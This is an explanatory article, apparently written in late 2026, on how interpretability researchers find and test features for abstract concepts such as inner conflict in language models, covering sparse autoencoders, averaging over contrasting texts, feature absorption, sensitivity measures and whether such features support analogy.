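# Features for abstract concepts in language models, and what they show about analogy

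## What it means for a feature to represent an abstract concept

A language model handles text as lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers stand for which ideas. Much of this work involves looking for features, which are directions in the numbers that researchers take to stand for one property of the text. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some stood for physical things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and one stood for the abstract concept of inner conflict. Nearby features stood for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Anthropic took this to mean that the model's internal arrangement of concepts at least somewhat matches human ideas of similarity, and added that this "might be the origin" of Claude's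 skill with analogies and metaphors.

Anthropic reported no experiment on analogies in the announcement, and conceded that "understanding the representations the model uses doesn't tell us how it uses them". To judge whether the suggestion is right, we first need to define what it means to call something a feature for inner conflict.

### Directions inside a model

A model of this kind cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a further block that works on every token separately. Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes something and adds it:

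$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{per-token block output}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, the vector at one token after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the sum at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added, so researchers can split it into separate contributions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used activations from the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features.

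Attention heads also matter for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any further training. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty".

An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. If $\phi$ is a unit vector along the feature, the projection $\phi^\top h$ gives roughly how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$. Researchers compare two features by their cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the finding about inner conflict, "near" means a high cosine similarity. A value close to zero is much less informative, because almost any two random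 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that concepts correspond to directions. Most later work on language models has adopted the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but part of the evidence is older and involves analogies. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in vectors learned for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such results can be fragile. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on such analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

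The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers some. The strong version looks false. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the test data for each claim. Their best illustration comes from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues used a linear classifier to read off whether a square held a black or a white piece, and got 62–75% right. Accuracy rose to 99% when they asked instead whether the piece was "mine" or "yours",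 because that description fitted the way the network stored the board. Anyone who looks for "inner conflict" in Claude similarly risks asking for a concept that differs slightly from the one the model represents.

A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a model seems to distinguish far more concepts than that. Under a second hypothesis, called superposition, models do this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$, but features interfere with each other because their directions overlap. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), five features share a plane, with their directions spaced evenly 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting onto one of them gives about 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds cos 72°, or about 0.31.

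Networks sometimes learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so overlapping directions cause little interference.

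Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain than the literature often implies. The usual sign of superposition is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Either way, a single neuron is rarely the right place to look for a feature, so Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large set. Either way, too, a weak reading for one feature may come from another that points partly in the same direction.

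### Topics, abstract concepts and relations

A feature could track a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge quite well by responding to particular words, because texts about the bridge share its name and a fairly small stock of other words (San Francisco, fog, toll). Accounts of an abstract concept such as inner conflict may not share even one noun. For example, one might describe a soldier with family on the other side, and another a woman who cannot decide whether to leave her husband.

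Templeton and colleagues describe a clearer case from computer code, where it is easier to tell whether the concept is present. One of their features was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not when the misspelling was in English prose. It was also active on an attempt to divide by zero. A misspelled name and a division by zero look nothing alike, but both are errors in code, which seems to be what the feature represents.

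A relational concept, such as "opposite of" or "author of", links two things. The idea goes back to *Structure-Mapping* (1983), in which the psychologist Dedre Gentner separates attributes, which describe one object, as in LARGE(x), from relations, which take two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) applies the idea to language models: "hot → cold" and "big → small" share the relation "opposite of" but no words.

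A feature's activation at a token is a single number. It can indicate that a sentence involves opposition, but it cannot by itself record what is opposed to what. The concept of inner conflict, for example, has parts (a person and at least two things pulling that person in different directions), while a feature for it may indicate only that the passage involves inner conflict. That would be enough for sorting texts by theme, but not for analogy, which depends on the parts.

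### Analogy as a matching of roles

The simplest analogies are proportional: A is to B as C is to D. Gentner uses 3:6::2:4 to show that the quality of an analogy depends only on the relation within each pair. People don't think it is a better analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. In both analogies, the second number in each pair is twice the first.

Gentner's structure-mapping theory extends this to whole situations. When people hear that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system, they carry knowledge from a base, the solar system, to a target, the atom. They first match the objects, pairing the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. Three rules then determine what else carries over. People drop attributes of objects, such as the sun's yellow color. They tend to keep relations between objects, so they infer that the electron revolves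 around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun. They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, a preference she calls systematicity. For example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over, because mass, force, distance and motion constrain one another. If the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it. The difference in temperature has no such connection to the orbits.

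Structural alignment is this pairing of parts by the roles they play. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that the sun corresponds to the proton because of how each relates to the other parts of its system, not because the two objects are alike. "A sunflower looks like the sun" is true, but it matches only appearances, not relations between parts.

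Looser similarity still plays a part in human analogy. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) divides the process into retrieving an earlier case from memory, mapping it onto the present one and evaluating the result. Retrieval depends heavily on surface similarity. When Trench and Minervino asked people to argue a point by analogy, in situations that paralleled films they had seen, 70% drew on the film if the situation resembled it on the surface and 30% if it did not. The arrangement of features that Anthropic found might plausibly help with retrieval, since a text about a breakup would bring the model's activations close to those for divided loyalties. But mapping would mean pairing the partner someone is leaving with the cause someone else is betraying, and nearness between features does not provide that pairing.

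### Four claims about a feature

"The model has a feature for inner conflict" can mean any of four things, and the evidence that supports one may leave the next untouched:

1. The feature is active when the concept is present.
2. It stays active when the wording changes and the concept does not, and it is silent when only the usual words are present.
3. It changes what the model does.
4. The model uses it to carry a relation from one case to another.

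Authors differ on how much of this they require before calling something a "feature". Templeton and colleagues use the word for every unit of their sparse autoencoder, including units nobody has examined. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the concept and to have a causal bearing on it, so when they call something a feature they are making a claim about behaviour. They still warn against concluding too much when a feature meets both conditions. For example, a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests may be one of several ways the model represents refusal.

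A feature may be active in every passage about opposites that a researcher tries without representing the concept "opposite of". Such passages are full of words like "versus" and "unlike", so a feature for those words would be active in them too. The researcher could tell a feature for "versus" from one for "opposite of" by testing "the soup was hot when she sat down and cold when she got up", where the "versus" feature should be inactive, and "Arsenal versus Chelsea", where it should be active.

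Even if the candidate feature passes the test in both French and English, the model may still arrive at "dirty" by some other route. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between information that can be read out of an activation and information that later layers use. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They ranked the attention heads in each of four models by how consistently a head's output tracked the same relation across languages and question formats, and separately by how much restoring its output repaired the model's answer to a scrambled prompt. In all four models, the top five heads on one ranking were entirely different from the top five on the other.

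Now suppose that raising the feature's activation makes "dirty" more likely after "clean". The feature could do this by promoting words that often appear with the previous one, in which case it might also make "soap" more likely. For the model to be using an analogy, it has to get the relation from "hot" and "cold" and apply it to "clean", and the feature has to take part in that process. Prompts in which a word's opposite differs from its usual companion would begin to test this. Anthropic's remark about analogies is a claim that features play this role, and its evidence was a map of which features lie close together.

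The later claims about an abstract concept are stronger, but one of them can be true even if an earlier one is false. Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from the attention heads that most influenced the answer. These vectors steered the models strongly when the new prompt had the same format as the prompts they came from. But for the same relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. A vector can therefore control a model's answers about opposites and still depend on the question's format, so even a large change in behaviour does not replace the test with different wording.

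## How to find a candidate feature

To test any of these claims, researchers first need a candidate direction. They usually train a sparse autoencoder and search its features for the concept, or collect texts with and without the concept and take the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the choice of method depends mainly on whether researchers already know what they are looking for. An autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but simpler methods often work better for a concept chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues cite results from Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, probably because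 an autoencoder only approximates the activations and so loses some of their information. Anthropic found its inner conflict feature with an autoencoder, but someone checking whether another model has one would probably do better to start with the averages.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder learns to reproduce $h$, the activation at one token and one layer. Its first part, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

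$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Feature $i$ has its own weights $w_i$ and its own offset $b_i$. A negative offset works as a threshold, because the feature stays at zero until $h$ lines up well enough with the weights. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

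When researchers compare two features by cosine similarity, they normally compare these decoder directions. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over a large body of text to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

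In an invented example, the activation has two numbers, (3, 1), and there are two features whose directions have length 1, one along each axis. $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the encoder gives activations of 2.8 and 0.9, the decoder produces (2.8, 0.9). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.7 = 0.37, and the loss is 0.42.

Activations of 3 and 1 would reproduce the input perfectly, with a loss of 0.40. But 2.95 and 0.95 give a slightly lower loss of 0.395, because the small error adds less to the loss than the reduced penalty removes. The penalty therefore makes every activation a little too small, and in this example it would reduce any contribution below 0.05 to zero, which is how the network becomes sparse. A real autoencoder has many more features than the activation has numbers, so many combinations of features could rebuild the same activation, and the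 penalty favours those that need little activity.

The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep the $K$ largest activations and set the rest to zero.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A concept the model represents could be in the unexplained part, which was up to 35%. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in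 use.

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To find a candidate, researchers run a passage that contains the concept through the model, list the features that are active on it, and look up the other texts on which each of those features is most active. They often have a language model describe what those texts have in common.

The features that most affect a model's next word can be better candidates than the most active ones. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". Leaving aside features that responded to the start of the text, the most active feature stood for a wish to be alone. The next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". The researchers then ranked the features by how much each one raised the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" as the next word.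 The wish to be alone again came near the top, but the other leading feature stood for sadness, which the text does not mention. Ranking features this way is useful for finding an abstract concept, provided the prompt's continuation depends on that concept.

### Averaging over contrasting texts

The other procedure needs no autoencoder. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used it to find directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model more recent than Claude 3 Sonnet. They proceeded as follows:

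1. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. There were 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, so each emotion had 1,200 stories.
2. They ran the model on each story and averaged its residual stream activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
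4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions along which those activations varied most, taking enough of them to account for 50% of the variance. They then removed these directions from each emotion's vector.

If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar{h}$ is the mean across emotions, the third and fourth steps amount to:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}, \qquad v_e' = v_e - \sum_k (u_k^\top v_e)\, u_k$$

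Here the $u_k$ are unit vectors along the directions from the neutral transcripts. Using made-up numbers again, suppose activations on the stories about desperation average (5, 2) and the mean across emotions is (4, 1). The difference is (1, 1). If activations on neutral text vary mostly along the second axis, the fourth step removes the second component and leaves (1, 0).

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common regardless of emotion, such as being short fiction about characters and being written by the model. The topics should largely cancel out too, since every emotion had the same 100. This leaves whatever sets desperation apart from the other emotions. If Sofroniew and colleagues had instead subtracted the average for instruction manuals, the vector would have pointed partly towards emotion in general and partly towards fiction.

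Sofroniew and colleagues added the fourth step because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected activity along their vectors. The step reduced fluctuation between tokens, although their main findings held without it. On the original stories, the vectors were generally most active where a character's emotion was expressed or could be inferred, which suggests that they don't mainly reflect the stories' style. Adding a vector to the model's activations also changed what the model wrote and preferred. The researchers still think the vectors probably retain some accidental features of the stories.

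They say that much the same method would work for other concepts. For inner conflict, the contrasting stories must be chosen carefully. If half the stories are about people torn between two loyalties and half are about people enjoying a picnic, the difference will mostly capture unhappiness. A better comparison would be with people who are just as unhappy but know what they want, or who are in conflict with somebody else. The method also returns a vector even when the model has no matching concept. For example, subtracting the average for stories written on Tuesdays from the average for stories written on Wednesdays would give a direction, but that wouldn't show that the model has any such concept. An autoencoder avoids this weakness because it isn't given a concept to find, but it may not produce a feature for a concept that the model does have.

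### Which layer, and how many features

Both procedures require a choice of layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer in the hope of finding abstract features. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers than the inner part of the per-token block, so training an autoencoder for it takes less compute. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors at every layer but reported most of their results from about two-thirds of the way through. They had evidence that layers around this depth abstractly represent the emotion that shapes the text the model is about to write. The best layer may differ from concept to concept. Computing averages at all layers takes little compute, whereas each additional layer usually means training another autoencoder.

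Researchers also have to choose how many features an autoencoder will learn. They call this set of features a dictionary, and a small dictionary omits many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a feature for each borough, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active features on the name's last token, had the model describe what each responded to, and asked a person whether any description singled out that borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million features.

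Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it comes up. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N working features was more likely than not to have a feature for a name that came up at least about once in every N tokens of the training text. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million working features, that means about once in every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

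This rule is hard to apply to inner conflict. Templeton and colleagues could count "lead" or "Chicago" by searching for the word, though "lead" gave some false matches, but a word search can't count passages about people who are torn. Such passages are presumably common, and the inner conflict feature came from the smallest of the three dictionaries, so a feature for an abstract concept may well be easier to find than one for an obscure London borough.

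If you can't find a feature for a concept, the model may still represent it with a combination of other features. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. The model might similarly represent inner conflict by combining features for wanting, reluctance and guilt.

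### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, a problem researchers call feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two more specific features in its place, and the largest had eleven. Splitting does little harm if all the parts are easy to recognise. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L", which are obviously related. But the number of features for a concept, and how narrow each one is, depends partly on the size of the dictionary. If a search for inner conflict in a very large dictionary turned up only a feature for hesitating over a divorce, that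 would not show that the model lacks the general concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words beginning with "s". Its F1 score, which combines the share of those words it was active on with the share of its activations that were correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on the word "short", which the model could spell. The dictionary had another feature for "short", whose direction had a "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so the component contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" component first, setting the feature to zero made no significant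 difference.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 whenever the word is "short". Two separate features can rebuild the activation perfectly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. But a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions can also rebuild it perfectly, at a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$, because the sum has length $\sqrt{2}$. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss by using the single feature on "short" and leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive.

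Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy setting where they knew the true features. They generated activations from four perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with room for exactly four. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature failed to activate whenever the more specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

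Changing the autoencoders' size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Autoencoders with few active features tended to learn features that were rarely wrong but missed many cases, and those with many active features tended to do the opposite. None of them identified first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on the model's activations.

Abstract concepts are especially prone to absorption because they nearly always appear through something more specific. Every divided loyalty is a case of inner conflict, just as every "short" is a word beginning with "s". If the dictionary has a feature for divided loyalties, the inner conflict feature may not activate on those passages, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it represents something narrower or that the model failed to recognise the conflict. A researcher can check for absorption by training a linear classifier for the concept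 on labelled passages and looking for cases that the classifier detects and the feature does not. If another feature is strongly active in those cases and points partly in the classifier's direction, absorption is the likely explanation.

### How common abstract features are

Most autoencoders reconstruct activations one token at a time. Each activation contains information about the subject of the passage, but also about the token itself, its grammatical role and the punctuation around it. An autoencoder can lower its error by capturing any of these. Only a limited number of features can be active on each token, and they often represent wording and format.

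Some researchers have therefore changed the autoencoder's training objective. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a text's meaning usually changes slowly from one token to the next, whereas its grammar changes with almost every word. They set aside 20% of the features as high-level ones and trained these to rebuild as much of the activation as they could without the others. The remaining 80% then filled in what was missing. An extra term in the loss favoured high-level features that were similar on neighbouring tokens and different on tokens from other texts. Without the requirement to differ between texts, the features could have met the similarity requirement by never changing.

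Bhalla and colleagues tried this on two small models, Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, using exam questions as the test text. On Pythia, the high-level features grouped tokens by the question they came from and by its subject, while the other features grouped them more by part of speech. An autoencoder with the same two-part structure but no term for neighbouring tokens mostly grouped them by part of speech.

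Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, went further and trained autoencoders on whole passages, which they call chunks, of between 32 and 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk autoencoder takes the average activation over a chunk and rebuilds that average. In a chunk of 128 tokens, one striking word contributes less than 1% of the average, while the subject of the passage affects most of the tokens. The Cross-Chunk autoencoder has to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk in the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so no information can leak from one into the other. The exact wording of one passage is of little use for predicting the next, but its subject helps a great deal. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both tasks. (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe preliminary work on a related idea, with averages over whole turns of a conversation.)

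The choice of target affected how well the autoencoders matched passages from the same document. Wang and colleagues gave each autoencoder a passage and tested whether it could identify another from the same document among 749 candidates. The two passages shared at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal autoencoder, the best of those trained on single tokens.

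They also estimated how much of each dictionary consists of high-level features. All the autoencoders in this comparison used the same layer of the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same billion tokens of text and 65,536 features. From each dictionary Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random. For each feature, they showed a language model ten texts on which it was strongly active, all from different documents, without revealing which autoencoder the feature came from or how active it was. The feature passed if two conditions held:

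- One coherent concept, of meaning or function, was the best explanation for at least six of the ten texts.
- No rule about the surface of the text, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation mark, was enough to explain the pattern by itself.

| Autoencoder | What it rebuilds or predicts | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | the activation at each token | 17.2% |
| Temporal | the activation at each token, with steady high-level features | 16.8% |
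| Mean-Chunk | the average over a passage | 34.8% |

With samples of 1,000, chance could move these figures by two or three percentage points either way, so the gap between 17.2% and 34.8% is too large to be sampling error. If the samples are representative, the Mean-Chunk dictionary contains about 22,800 high-level features and the standard one about 11,300. Three versions of the Joint-Chunk autoencoder, which gave different weights to the neighbouring passage, came close to the Mean-Chunk result, at 29.5% to 34.4%.

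The low figure for the Temporal autoencoder doesn't necessarily contradict what Bhalla and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also reserved a fifth of its features for high-level content, but they sampled from the whole dictionary. If all the reserved features had passed and no others had, the figure would still have been about 20%. The Temporal method may separate meaning from grammar well while leaving most of its dictionary to grammar.

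These percentages probably overstate how many features are abstract in the sense that matters for inner conflict. A feature for climate change or for cats could pass, because texts about either can share a subject without sharing a phrase. The judge was also given only texts on which a feature was strongly active, so its verdicts don't show whether the feature was inactive when the concept was absent, or how often it missed the concept when it was present. A pass is therefore evidence mainly for the weakest claim about a feature, that it is active when the concept is present. Wang and colleagues tested a few features more strictly, and found that Mean-Chunk could often detect backtracking in a line of reasoning even after they removed cue words such as "wait".

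Averaging over a passage may make a feature for opposition easier to find, but the average no longer shows which words were opposed to which, which is a drawback for research on analogy. A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" is also shorter than the shortest chunk that Wang and colleagues used. Chunk-level features look more useful for themes like inner conflict than for relations between two particular words.

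### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Some researchers doubt that autoencoders are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are, and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata bases part of the argument on InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, the search for a candidate feature could begin with individual neurons.

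The results from Claude 3 Sonnet support the opposite conclusion. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the most closely matched neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also examined 50 random neurons by hand and found that these typically responded to several unrelated things. But this was one model from 2024, and its neurons might have been easier to interpret with better tools.

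The teams that did most to develop autoencoders have changed their priorities. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable parts and work out how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

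One way to translate an activation into English is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents the activation as a paragraph of English instead of a list of active features.

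This could make it much quicker to find a candidate. A researcher could collect the descriptions for a few hundred passages about characters who feel torn and see whether conflict keeps coming up, without searching a dictionary. The researcher would still need a vector to steer the model or compare directions, and the averaging procedure could supply one. The descriptions also need checking against other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and a description can help reconstruct an activation without faithfully describing what it represents.

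## How to check that it responds to the concept in any wording, language or medium

The name that researchers give a candidate feature is a guess about what it represents, and it can be wrong in two ways. If the feature is also active on texts that have nothing to do with the concept, it lacks specificity. If it is inactive on texts in which the concept is present, it lacks sensitivity. Writing $F$ for "the feature is active" and $C$ for "the concept is present":

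$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid F), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(F \mid C)$$

(Statisticians call the first of these precision, and use "specificity" for something else.)

A feature can score perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 passages involve inner conflict, and a feature is active on 20 passages, all about people hesitating over a divorce. Its specificity is 100%, because all 20 involve inner conflict, but its sensitivity is 20%. Someone who read only those 20 passages would see nothing wrong with the name "inner conflict".

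### Scoring the texts on which a feature is active

Specificity is the easier of the two to check, because the researcher already has the texts. Templeton and colleagues first read the texts on which a feature was most active. They then took about 1,000 activations of each of four features and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the proposed description fitted the text:

- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
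- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a distant part of it.
- 2: it is loosely related to the words on which the feature is active, or fits something near them.
- 3: it clearly fits those words.

The four features stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose them because they were easy to describe, so the scores don't show how a typical feature would do. For all four, the descriptions fitted the strongest activations very well and the weaker ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature on repair instructions about which holes to put a part through.

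This could have several causes. A weak activation may represent uncertainty, or something related to the concept that isn't an example of it. Other features with overlapping directions may be interfering. The autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows in the weaker cases.

Weak activations are also much more common than strong ones. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, the median text that activates the Golden Gate feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. If a feature such as the one for code errors were used as an alarm, a low threshold would set it off on a lot of correct code, and a high one would make it miss some real errors.

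Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does, and that setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. That is a good reason to care more about strong activations, but it doesn't make the feature's name accurate for weak ones. A claim that a feature represents inner conflict should therefore include the level of activation above which it holds.

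### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

To measure sensitivity, a researcher needs texts that contain the concept, and Templeton and colleagues found it hard to produce these without bias. They also worried that a feature might represent something narrower than its description. Such a feature would be inactive on many texts that fit the description, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the feature was unreliable or the description was too broad. They expected this problem to be worse for more abstract features.

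Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the second problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the description. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it and gave them to a language model, which wrote ten new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. When they added an automatic description to the prompt, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

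Tian and colleagues applied this to an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, the researchers had people compare some of them with the original excerpts, without saying which were which. People judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

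Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a larger dictionary has more narrow features that can activate in place of a general one.

These figures may be too favourable for abstract concepts. Tian and colleagues discarded rare features and those that often became inactive when they cut the text to ten tokens on either side of the active one. In the million-feature dictionaries, this removed 79% of the features. A feature for inner conflict may well need more than twenty-one tokens of context. The method also uses a feature's existing examples as the standard. If all the examples of a supposed inner conflict feature were about divorce, the new texts would be about divorce too, and the feature could score 100%. To find out whether the feature covers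 the concept, a researcher has to choose texts for the concept they express, not for their similarity to the feature's existing examples.

### Two investigations in computer code

Templeton and colleagues did this for two features that respond to code. The first was the code error feature. They began with a Python function that should have added two numbers called `left` and `right`, but had the second name misspelled as `rihgt`. Many explanations could account for the feature's activity on that name, so they varied the text:

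| Text | Feature | Explanation that this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| `rihgt` in a Python function | active | (starting point) |
| the same mistake in C and Scheme | active | it represents something specific to Python |
| "turn rihgt" in English directions | inactive | it represents typos in general, or the letters "rihgt" |
| dividing 1 by 0 in Python | active | it represents misspelled names in code |
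| asking a Python function to print a message −1 times | active | it represents only misspellings and impossible arithmetic |

Scheme was a good choice because it puts the plus sign before the two names instead of between them, so the code around the mistake looks quite different. The English directions are the most informative test because they are the only one in which the feature should be inactive. Without that test, a feature for typos would have explained the first two results, and a researcher who tried only examples of the concept could not have noticed a feature that was active on everything.

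The feature was also active on programs that wrote to an invalid memory address, passed text to a function that needed a number, or asserted that 1 equals 2.

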